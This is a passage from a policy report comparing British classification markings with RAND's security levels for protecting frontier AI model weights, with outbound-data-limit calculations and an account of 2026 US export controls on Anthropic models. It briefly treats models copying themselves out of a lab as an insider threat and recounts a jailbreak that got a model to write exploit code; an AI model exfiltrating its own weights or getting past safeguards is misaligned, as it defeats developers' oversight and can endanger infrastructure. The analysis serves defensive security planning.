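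*Guidance 1.5*, which accompanies the policy, compares the threat to OFFICIAL information with the threat to a large private company in Britain. Foreign intelligence services may well try to steal this information, but the government has decided not to pay for guaranteed protection against them.

*Guidance 1.5* warns departments that SECRET controls give no assured protection against long, sophisticated attacks by the most capable states, so departments that use the marking have to accept some risk. Only TOP SECRET controls are meant to withstand such attacks, and even they don't remove the risk completely.

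A laboratory's own weights have no classification marking. If officials applied the classification tests to them, the weights of a model that could help hackers damage the electricity grid would probably be SECRET, because the Cabinet Office puts serious damage to critical infrastructure in that tier. The weights of a model that could help a small group kill thousands of people would fit TOP SECRET. An older model that anyone can download would need no protection.

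Officials would have to revise these judgements often. A submarine design can stay sensitive for decades, but a model that is uniquely dangerous in March might be ordinary by December if other companies have released equally capable models.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced RAND's scale. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery, and armed break-ins. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, against an average technology company with basic security.

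Each security level is the protection needed against one of these classes of attacker. The level meant to stop criminal gangs has to include a defence against any method they could plausibly use. The researchers found eight methods that probably only state-level attackers could use, so a company that planned only for criminals could overlook them.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main protections, added to those of the level below |
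|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication, software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, access logs, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted ways to use the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
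| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

At SL3, a researcher testing an unreleased model would use software that ran the test and returned the results, with no easy way to copy the weights. More than one person would have to approve sensitive operations. The company would regularly search its data centres for hidden devices and hire skilled outsiders to attack its systems, sometimes with an employee's level of access.

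At SL4, the company enforces the most important limits in hardware rather than in ordinary software. It uses confidential computing as soon as suitable products are available. It also vets its investors, occasionally tests employees' integrity, and repeatedly checks its security by trying to steal its own weights.

At SL5, all weights except the copies that serve customers are on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody works near the weights unsupervised, and the company buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

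The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed a lot about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 protections would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operation. The higher levels are therefore informed estimates. RAND offers them as benchmarks for security teams and doesn't claim that following the list will make a company safe.

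The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought such a limit unnecessary or unrealistic. An example with invented probabilities shows why the number matters so much. If each person with access had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of 500 people would do so would be about 5%. Vetting that halved each person's risk would reduce this to about 2.5%, but cutting the group to ten people without vetting would reduce it to 0.1%. The calculation ignores outside hackers.

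### Newer standards

Two later publications have extended the scale. One of them, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), is a first draft of detailed requirements for the highest level, SL5. The group works with a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies, and wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Thiergart and colleagues define the attacker more precisely, as something like 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and know techniques far ahead of published research. They think the main reason to prepare for such an attack is that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research by themselves, which would make the weights much more valuable to a rival state.

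The draft puts the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each stay within one building and run only approved code. Other researchers can work from offices elsewhere, but those offices must meet demanding building standards taken from American rules for rooms that hold top-level intelligence. A laboratory that wanted its King's Cross staff to use such a network would need specially built rooms in London, and researchers couldn't log in from home.

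Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough for SL5, and suggest that governments might have to help through classified contracts or new laws. In Britain a classified contract wouldn't be enough, because researchers who worked only on the company's own weights would still have no obvious sponsor for security clearance.

The draft also covers models that might try to copy themselves out of the company, which it treats as a kind of insider threat. Many defences against spies would also help here, but this version has no measures designed specifically for AI systems.

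*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, applied the same approach to training methods. It identified 44 ways to steal them, some of which need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and proposed a separate five-level scale.

The study mainly recommends compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know the whole method. At the third level, companies would formally classify their methods. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. A laboratory that adopted these measures would resemble a weapons research centre more than a technology company, and many researchers would probably leave.

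### Matching the markings to the security levels

The table below matches each British marking to the RAND level that assumes the most similar attackers. These matches are inferences from the two sets of documents and have no official status.

| British marking | Closest RAND level | Reason | Main weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL | SL1 to SL2 | Its minimum computer controls aim to stop automated and opportunist attacks | It also expects insiders, whom RAND covers only from SL3 |
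| SECRET | SL3, and part of SL4 | It expects insiders, organised criminals and capable states | It gives no assurance against the most capable states |
| TOP SECRET | SL5 | Both assume that an advanced state will make the target a priority | RAND considered SL5 out of reach for companies in 2024 |

The OFFICIAL row depends on which part of the government's guidance one uses. *Guidance 1.5* says controls on OFFICIAL computer systems should protect against "automated or opportunist attack". This is very similar to RAND's definition of SL2, which covers most opportunistic attacks by professionals. The list of expected attackers includes some states, which might suggest SL4, but the controls are a better guide because they determine what an attacker would face.

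SECRET is the hardest classification to match to a security level. SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers, and the top countries can each run more than 100 of these a year. The SECRET controls seem designed to counter some of these operations, but *Guidance 1.5* tells departments that a sufficiently motivated state could succeed. Matching SECRET to SL3 is therefore safer, though its controls offer some protection beyond that level.

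The nearest published comparisons use American standards. RAND says SL5 should include protection equivalent to the American rules for Top Secret intelligence, which supports the TOP SECRET row. For SL3 it cites the standard that protects sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' computers, and for SL4 it cites the strictest FedRAMP standard, which covers unclassified federal data in cloud services. These two standards alone would put both levels below SECRET, but each is only one item in a longer list of measures, and SL4 also requires protections that an ordinary cloud service doesn't have.

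Thiergart and colleagues plan to publish a comparison of SL5 with Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud services that hold material up to Secret. They use Impact Level 6 as a starting point and add stricter requirements, so their plan doesn't imply that Secret-level protection is enough for SL5.

### Where the match fails

#### A public model has to stay online

SECRET systems run on dedicated networks that exchange very little information with outside systems. As with site clearance, OpenAI could meet these rules for a closed copy of ChatGPT but could hardly meet them for the public service.

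RAND's SL5 has the same problem, because its isolated network excludes the copies of the weights that serve customers. RAND recommends developing special hardware that would hold the weights and answer queries without ever releasing the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also limit their isolated network to development, training and internal use.

Once a company releases a model, identical copies run in several commercial data centres. The model is then only as well protected as the systems that serve it to the public, whatever standard the laboratory's own research network meets.

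#### OFFICIAL covers too much

Most government information is OFFICIAL, including routine letters and some papers whose loss could threaten someone's life. Departments can add controls for the more sensitive material, and the label OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE tells staff to take more care, but the expected attackers are no more capable than those for other OFFICIAL material.

The OFFICIAL level covers too wide a range of security to be useful for weights. One laboratory could keep a model on an ordinary cloud service with good passwords, and another could limit access to ten people and monitor every request. Both might meet the OFFICIAL minimum, although the second model would be far harder to steal. RAND's scale puts the first at SL2 and the second close to SL3.

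#### Clearance controls people more than copying

Under the SECRET rules, a person with a Security Check can have what *Guidance 1.5* calls "regular, uncontrolled access" to material they need for their work. This is reasonable for a report that someone has to read. But researchers rarely need to read a model's weights, so a laboratory can let them use the model without letting them hold a copy. RAND builds SL3 around the difference between using a model and holding its weights. The classification rules don't, probably because they were written with documents in mind.

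For the same reason, the British system may suit training methods better than weights. A researcher has to understand a method to use it, so vetting, private meeting rooms and the "need to know" rule all help. Officials already have instructions to discuss particularly sensitive material in rooms where nobody can overhear them, and to consider banning phones. A laboratory could adopt these practices for its most valuable methods without a government marking.

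### How long it takes to copy a model

A model's weights are easier to protect than a document because of their size. A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte each. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a thief about 2.2 hours.

If the laboratory installs hardware that lets only one gigabyte a day leave the building where it keeps the weights, stealing the same terabyte would take 1,000 days, or almost three years. The model would probably be obsolete by then, and the company would have had all that time to notice the theft.

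Security clearance makes theft of a model less likely, but a vetted researcher with an ordinary connection, or a hacker using that researcher's account, could still copy the model within a few hours. A limit on the connection's speed makes copying too slow to be worth attempting, even if the thief has the right password and nobody notices anything unusual.

Thiergart and colleagues make a limit on outbound data the final defence around their weight enclaves, because it should still work after the other defences have failed. Their draft gives one gigabyte a day as an example but leaves each organisation to set its own figure, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

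#### What researchers could still do

At roughly six bytes a word, a limit of one gigabyte a day would allow about 170 million words of text. Shared equally among 500 researchers, that is about 330,000 words each, more than anyone could read in a day. Some of the allowance would usually go unused. If the researchers normally used 900 megabytes a day, a thief who wanted to avoid disturbing them would have only 100 megabytes a day and would need 10,000 days to copy one terabyte.

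Other kinds of research would be harder. Studying a model's internal calculations may require far more data than that, so the analysis would have to run inside the protected building. Thiergart and colleagues suggest summarising results before they leave the building and removing the long reasoning that models write before an answer. Training one model across several sites would be much harder, because the sites have to exchange large updates. Staff might have to carry encrypted drives between sites, and those drives would need protection too.

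#### Where a limit helps less

A public service needs a much higher limit. If ten million people each received 2,000 words a day, the answers would total about 120 gigabytes daily. The table shows how that changes the result. It also includes a model that the thief has compressed to half a byte per parameter, which usually makes the model slightly worse, and a training method that takes up ten kilobytes.

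| Data allowed out | Model at one byte per parameter | Model at half a byte per parameter | Training method of ten kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gigabit per second, no daily limit | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | Well under a second |
| 120 gigabytes a day | 8.3 days | 4.2 days | Well under a second |
| One gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 500 days | About a second |

A limit on a public service might still give the company a few days to detect a theft, even if the thief could use all of the capacity without customers noticing. A real theft would probably take longer, because the thief would have to share the capacity with customers. But the protection is much weaker than for an internal research model.

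This may partly explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed so strongly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered the limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The first view seems right for an unreleased model that a few hundred people use, and the second is more convincing for a popular chatbot.

A limit would not protect the training method. It also would not stop someone from removing a storage drive or persuading an engineer to change the setting, so the company would still need guards and a small number of trusted administrators. Vetting those administrators would be a much better use of the government's time than vetting every researcher.

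### What the companies claim

#### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, recommends a security level for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* gives the level for misuse, such as helping with cyberattacks, as "Security Level 2+". This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND's SL3 covers largely the same attackers, but by recommending SL2+ Google doesn't claim to have every SL3 protection.

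On the table of British markings, this would fall between OFFICIAL and SECRET. It doesn't include capable states, which SECRET does.

Google can also accept a level below the recommended one if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If the whole industry protected its models badly, Google could therefore consider equally bad protection acceptable. It can do the same if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

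Google's framework applies security conditions to further development as well as to release, which matters because a spy may want a model before customers get it. But Google requires a full assessment of a new model's dangerous abilities only before its first external release. It may run earlier tests, and it says it applies some protection before a model reaches the threshold, but an unreleased Gemini model could still be dangerous for a while before Google formally decides how well to protect it.

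Google decides whether its own security is good enough. It says its systems undergo penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, but these general infrastructure tests are not an outside assessment of whether Gemini's weights meet Security Level 2+.

#### Anthropic

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's own scale, which covers misuse as well as theft. ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3, and the shared number does not show that the two are equivalent.

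The policy recommends RAND's SL4 for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need roughly that level once a model could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, or could greatly speed up AI research, but it doesn't promise to reach SL4 alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains why. Anthropic believes that if it accepted burdensome restrictions and its rivals didn't, it might fall behind, and that this would make AI less safe overall.

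This supports the case for a common rule, since Anthropic is effectively saying it would do more if its rivals, including those outside Britain, had to as well.

Anthropic's policy makes an unusual exception for countries and companies that accept a credible safety regime, who needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. If the US and Britain both joined such a regime, their laboratories could concentrate on attackers outside it. British security officials would probably be uncomfortable with that, because friendly states also spy on each other's companies.

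Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap says that the company must improve its preparedness "quickly and dramatically". Anthropic lists protection against theft first among the areas that need work, and it plans ambitious research into defences against the best-funded attackers.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that assess its own models and safeguards. The contents list of the first, from February 2026, includes a section on notable security controls. Anthropic aims to have independent experts review these reports. This is better than no outside check, but a reviewer learns less from reading an account of the defences than from trying to get past them.

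#### OpenAI

OpenAI's level is harder to establish. Thiergart and colleagues thank its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, for contributing to the SL5 draft, along with Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. This suggests that all three companies have people who take the highest level seriously. It doesn't show that any of them has reached it, and the contributors may not agree with everything in the draft.

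#### Who could check

For the lower levels, a RAND study of training methods suggests that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" many of the necessary measures. This is an informed guess about the industry, not the result of inspecting a particular company.

Even the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies on companies to check themselves. Its building rules come from the American intelligence system, where the government approves each secure room, but the draft gives that job to the company's own chief security officer or site manager. ISAC sends its own advisers to sites that hold SECRET material, so the British system has more independent inspectors, although RAND's scale has more suitable tests.

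Ministers could combine the two without giving the weights a marking. Under SL4, a company is already expected to try to steal its own weights, using both automated tools and skilled people. The National Cyber Security Centre could ask to watch one of these attempts, choose which employee account it starts from, and measure how much data gets out before someone stops it.

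## When American and British orders conflict

A laboratory that agreed to let the National Cyber Security Centre watch a staged theft of its weights might still need US permission first. The British observer would be a foreign national, and in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models.

An American company's London office has to follow British law, but its parent has to follow American law wherever its staff are. These obligations nearly conflicted twice in 2026, over Anthropic's own staff in June and over AISI in September.

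### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and repair security flaws.

At 5:21pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the main requirement, which was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide, or to any "foreign person" wherever they were. It applied immediately and had no end date, and the company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

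Anthropic switched both models off for all users within hours. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models kept working.

Lutnick's letter didn't explain the danger, so the public learned the reasons from officials and Anthropic. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official told reporters that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak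 made a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety.

Anthropic obeyed the directive but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code.

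The company ran those tests itself, but rivals could easily repeat them. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies a different weakness in Anthropic's position. The company had spent months describing this type of model as exceptionally dangerous, then argued that bypassing the safeguards had revealed nothing special.

On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the US government earlier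 access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### What counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can send one to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. BIS had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

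The letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. A separate rule allows controls on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied both powers together to people in every country, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented.

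Anthropic described the order as a ban on foreign nationals, but the legal term "foreign person" is slightly narrower. It excludes US permanent residents, so the order didn't cover British engineers with green cards.

The order applied to several kinds of transaction, which HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists:

- An export sends the model out of the US.
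- A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer passes it to someone else within the same foreign country.
- A deemed export releases it to a foreign person inside the US, which American law treats as an export to that person's home country.

The rule on in-country transfers could matter a lot in London. If Anthropic's office there had held a copy of Mythos 5, it would have needed an American licence to give it to AISI elsewhere in the city, even though the copy would not have left Britain.

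Copying a model's weights fits these definitions fairly easily, because the weights are the technology. Lawyers disagree about whether sending a question to a model on an American server also counts. BIS said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export, and companies have relied on those opinions since, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

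The American government's best reply is that access gives away some of the technology by making distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. American rules don't treat giving a foreign person the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person could reconstruct the source code from it.

An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

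### A British researcher that evening

Suppose a British researcher at Anthropic's London office has Security Check (SC) clearance and is at home, testing Mythos 5 on a server in the US. Lutnick's letter reaches the company at 10:21pm London time. Anthropic then needs a licence to let her continue. She also can't use a coding tool that runs on Fable 5 to do the work, because a deemed export can happen through indirect use, as The National Law Review points out.

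Her British security clearance doesn't help, because the order depended on nationality and place and made no exception for vetted people, allied countries or secure buildings. Developed Vetting wouldn't help either, nor would moving her work to a room that the Industry Security Assurance Centre had approved.

The table applies the letter's wording to her and some possible colleagues.

| Person | Location | Would Anthropic need a licence? | Reason |
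|---|---|---|---|
| British researcher with SC | London | Yes | She is a foreign person outside the US |
| British researcher with SC | San Francisco | Yes | Access there is a deemed export to Britain |
| British researcher with a green card | San Francisco | No | Permanent residents aren't foreign persons |
| American researcher | London | Probably | The letter covered every foreign destination, whoever the recipient was |
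| American researcher | San Francisco | No | Neither the person nor the place is foreign |

The American in London is the hardest case because Anthropic's public summary mentioned only foreign nationals, but the quoted letter also covered exports to any destination. A cautious lawyer would probably have told both colleagues at King's Cross to stop.

For the next two weeks the British researcher could work on Anthropic's other models. The letter of 26 June exempted "Anthropic's foreign national employees", which probably included her, although her formal employer may be the British subsidiary. If the exemption covered her, for four days she could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for the public.

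*Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the order could stop Anthropic's employees in Britain from using the models. Neither the company nor the press seems to have said what those employees could still do, so the actual effect on London staff is mostly unknown. Rozenshtein warned that controls on weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. If Anthropic's London safety researchers lost access, they couldn't have tested the new filter on the models it was meant to protect.

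If someone had used the researcher's account to copy Mythos 5 that weekend, Anthropic's British security staff could have examined her laptop and spoken to the police, but they might not have been allowed to open the model's files to see what the thief had taken.

Anthropic broke no British law by obeying Washington's order on the night of 12 June. Nothing in British law required it to keep the models running, and London had issued no conflicting order. A British customer might have complained about the interruption, but according to Mishcon de Reya, most contracts with AI suppliers let the supplier suspend a service to comply with regulations.

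### The American reasons and the British concern

The American government had a serious reason to act quickly. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If a hostile intelligence service used it to find a way into an American power company, Washington couldn't undo the damage by withdrawing access later. An administration official said other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because they were less capable, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

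American export law already defines nationality, so officials could use it the same day, although it is a crude way to decide whom to trust. They had no quick way to check the backgrounds of foreign users, and an exception for Britain would have led other allies to ask for one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also said BIS hadn't needed formal approval from other departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

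Some outsiders thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the cyber security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

British ministers had an equally serious concern that a close ally had treated British citizens the same as everyone else, including citizens of hostile states. Sir Keir Starmer's government, then in office, asked for an exemption, and Washington replied that there was "zero chance", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so attackers could exploit the same flaws in Britain while British defenders had lost a tool for finding them.

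*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House, argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes leaves the US no better prepared for a global crisis and weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need to handle one. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security had become a national security weakness. According to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, the minister who answered stressed Britain's need for its own AI capabilities but didn't directly address the security question.

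Jobs in London are also at risk. If an American company's researchers there can lose access to its newest model within hours, its managers have a reason to put the most important work elsewhere.

The American reasons justify a short delay in releasing a powerful new model better than they justify locking out the developer's own staff, whom the company can monitor. Lutnick seems to have accepted this to some extent, since he exempted those employees before he restored public access. The British complaint is strongest on the lack of notice and of any way for an ally to appeal. It is weaker as an objection to American controls in general, because a British government with a model like Mythos 5 would probably want to control who used it too.

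### The models withheld from AISI

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and, for the first time, didn't give AISI a model to test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company announced that only a set of American organisations could use it. OpenAI was still cooperating, and AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. At that point the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 looked like Anthropic's own.

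On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official said that the US wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they’re American companies".

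This explanation fits GPT-6 Astra only if American officials had finished testing the model before AISI began. Neither government has published the dates.

A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard reprinted. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister since the June dispute. He had just argued at the United Nations in New York that AISI should play a leading role in making AI safe. His government responded that AISI was still working closely with the US government and the companies.

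This was a request, not a licensing order, so OpenAI and Anthropic had no legal duty to comply. But they had seen what could follow a refusal. In July Kessler had told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process in the president's June order. AISI, which relies on voluntary access, had no comparable way to pressure the companies.

On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, announced that Britain had worked with the US "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. NDTV Profit, reprinting Bloomberg, described this as a reversal of American policy. According to The Indian Express, ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. That may be why Narayan spoke of retaining it.

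His announcement did not make clear whether AISI would now receive models at the same time as American testers or still have to wait until they had finished. A few days' delay would hardly matter for a model that was months from release, but it could take up all of AISI's testing time if the company was in a hurry. Narayan named one model that AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so AISI's work on Argon doesn't prove that those two companies had resumed sharing.

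When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident that AISI could test the latest models. By early December, neither government appeared to have published the arrangement's terms.

Withholding models from AISI also makes it harder to protect the London offices. If researchers at King's Cross were working on a model that no British official had tested, MI5 and the National Protective Security Authority would have little basis for judging how much a foreign state would want it. They would have to rely on the company's description or whatever the Americans chose to share.

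### Other laws that could collide

The June and September disputes ended through negotiation, partly because Britain had given the companies no orders of its own. Other laws could leave a London employee with duties to both countries. The table summarises these laws.

| Demand | Who must comply | What a London employee may tell the American parent | How a conflict would probably end |
|---|---|---|---|
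| American export control order | The American company, and anyone abroad who holds the controlled item | Normally anything, though the parent may need a licence to share the model with her | A licence, talks between governments or an American court case |
| American data order | American providers, for customer data they control in any country | Normally anything, within data protection law | An American judge weighs both countries' interests |
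| British data order under the UK–US agreement | The American provider that receives it | Normally anything, unless the order requires secrecy | The provider objects and the two governments discuss it |
| British surveillance notice | The operator it names, even one abroad | Nothing about the notice without a minister's permission | A review in Britain, talks between governments or withdrawal of the product |
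| British official secrets | Anyone whom the government has entrusted with them | Nothing classified without official permission | The two governments' agencies share the information directly |
| British export controls | Anyone sending a controlled item out of Britain | Anything uncontrolled; controlled technology needs a licence | A British licence |

#### Orders for customers' data

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 makes clear that American communications and cloud companies must hand over customer data they control when they receive a valid order, even if they store it abroad. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, has warned that American authorities can therefore demand data that Amazon and Microsoft hold in the UK, according to Computer Weekly. An American court can also order OpenAI to hand over conversations that a British company pays it to store in the UK.

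The Act covers customers' messages and records, so it doesn't reach a laboratory's own weights. Prosecutors investigating a theft of weights would more likely use an ordinary subpoena, which can require an American parent company to produce documents it controls, even if a foreign subsidiary holds them.

A London employee who helped to collect the data could normally discuss the order with the parent, although British data protection law limits which personal details she could send abroad. If the customer isn't American and lives outside the US, the provider can ask an American judge to cancel or change the order. It must show that handing over the data would probably break the law of a country, such as Britain, that has a data agreement with the US. The judge then weighs the interests of both countries.

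The UK–US data access agreement, in force since October 2022, also lets British authorities send orders for data about serious crime directly to American companies. Before that, American law often prevented them from handing over the content of messages. If MI5 suspected that a foreign agent in London was using ChatGPT to write false job applications to a laboratory, British authorities could use the agreement to seek those conversations from OpenAI. They can't use it to target Americans or people in the US, and American authorities can't use it to target people in Britain. In a case with suspects in both countries, each government would therefore need other legal routes for some of the evidence.

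#### Notices under the Investigatory Powers Act

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval, issue a notice requiring a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help with lawful surveillance. The government can serve this notice on a company abroad. The Act defines an operator so broadly that it may include a company offering a chatbot, though no court appears to have decided this.

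The recipient and its employees need a minister's permission to reveal that the notice exists. If the Home Office served one on OpenAI's British subsidiary, a lawyer in London couldn't forward it to the head office in San Francisco without that permission. The Home Office would probably give permission or serve the notice on the parent, because the London office couldn't change servers in the US by itself.

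In a similar conflict, Apple switched something off while the governments argued, as Anthropic did in June. In February 2025 it withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users, after press reports that the Home Office had ordered it to provide access. Apple couldn't confirm that the order existed. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but the press later reported a narrower order covering only British users.

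These notices concern surveillance, so ministers couldn't use them to set security standards for model weights. The notices could make a laboratory less secure, because a hacker could find and use a hidden way for the police to read users' conversations.

#### Official secrets

Suppose MI5 tells a vetted security manager in London that a foreign service has recruited someone in the company's San Francisco office. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a person the government has entrusted with this kind of information can commit an offence by disclosing it without authority if the disclosure is damaging, and the Act has no exception for telling an employer.

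MI5 could avoid the problem by giving the same warning to the FBI, which could speak to the head office under American rules. It could also agree beforehand on a few people at the parent company whom the London manager may tell.

An American court could make the situation worse by ordering the parent to produce every document about the suspected leak. The company would have to explain that some papers in London belonged to the British government and ask officials in both countries to settle the matter. American judges consider foreign secrecy laws but can still order disclosure.

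#### Export controls on weights

Neither country appears to list AI model weights as a controlled export. The Biden administration created such a listing in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the listing. Lutnick's letter controlled two named models without adding weights to the general list. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could later use a temporary category for new technologies, so that every developer would know which models worried the government.

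British export controls mainly cover goods and technology leaving the country, and nationality matters much less than under American rules. A British employee at Google DeepMind can normally show controlled code to a French colleague at the next desk without an export licence, though there are exceptions, such as for help with weapons of mass destruction. Britain controls some tools for deploying hacking software, but a model trained for general use probably doesn't count as one, even if it is good at hacking.

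If Britain did add model weights to its export control list, Google DeepMind might need a licence to send a model from London to its parent company in California. Ministers would probably issue a general licence for the US, as they already do for many sensitive goods. Refusing to issue one would give Britain some control over models developed in London, but Google could respond by training and storing every new model in the US.

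### Whether Britain could forbid a company to comply

Under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, British ministers can forbid businesses in the UK from complying with another country's trade measures if those measures apply outside that country and damage British trading interests.

British ministers used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop companies in Europe from supplying equipment with American parts or technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. They directed four companies in Britain not to comply, including John Brown Engineering, which was building turbines in Scotland with American parts. Washington penalised the companies that delivered, then lifted its restrictions in November after negotiating with its allies.

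The Act might have applied to Anthropic's British subsidiary in June 2026, though there is no public sign that ministers considered this. Using it would have achieved very little. John Brown already had what it needed to finish the turbines in its own factory, but a researcher at King's Cross had only a server account. The parent company could close that account from California, and a British direction to the London office couldn't have reopened it.

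The law would be more useful if the weights were on British machines run by a British company. Ministers could then direct that company to keep the model running despite an American order. But American export controls cover transfers within Britain, so Washington could punish the company by cutting off its supply of American chips and software. The company would have to choose between a British fine and losing the equipment its business depends on, and most companies would probably pay the fine.

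## Whether British and American clearances carry across

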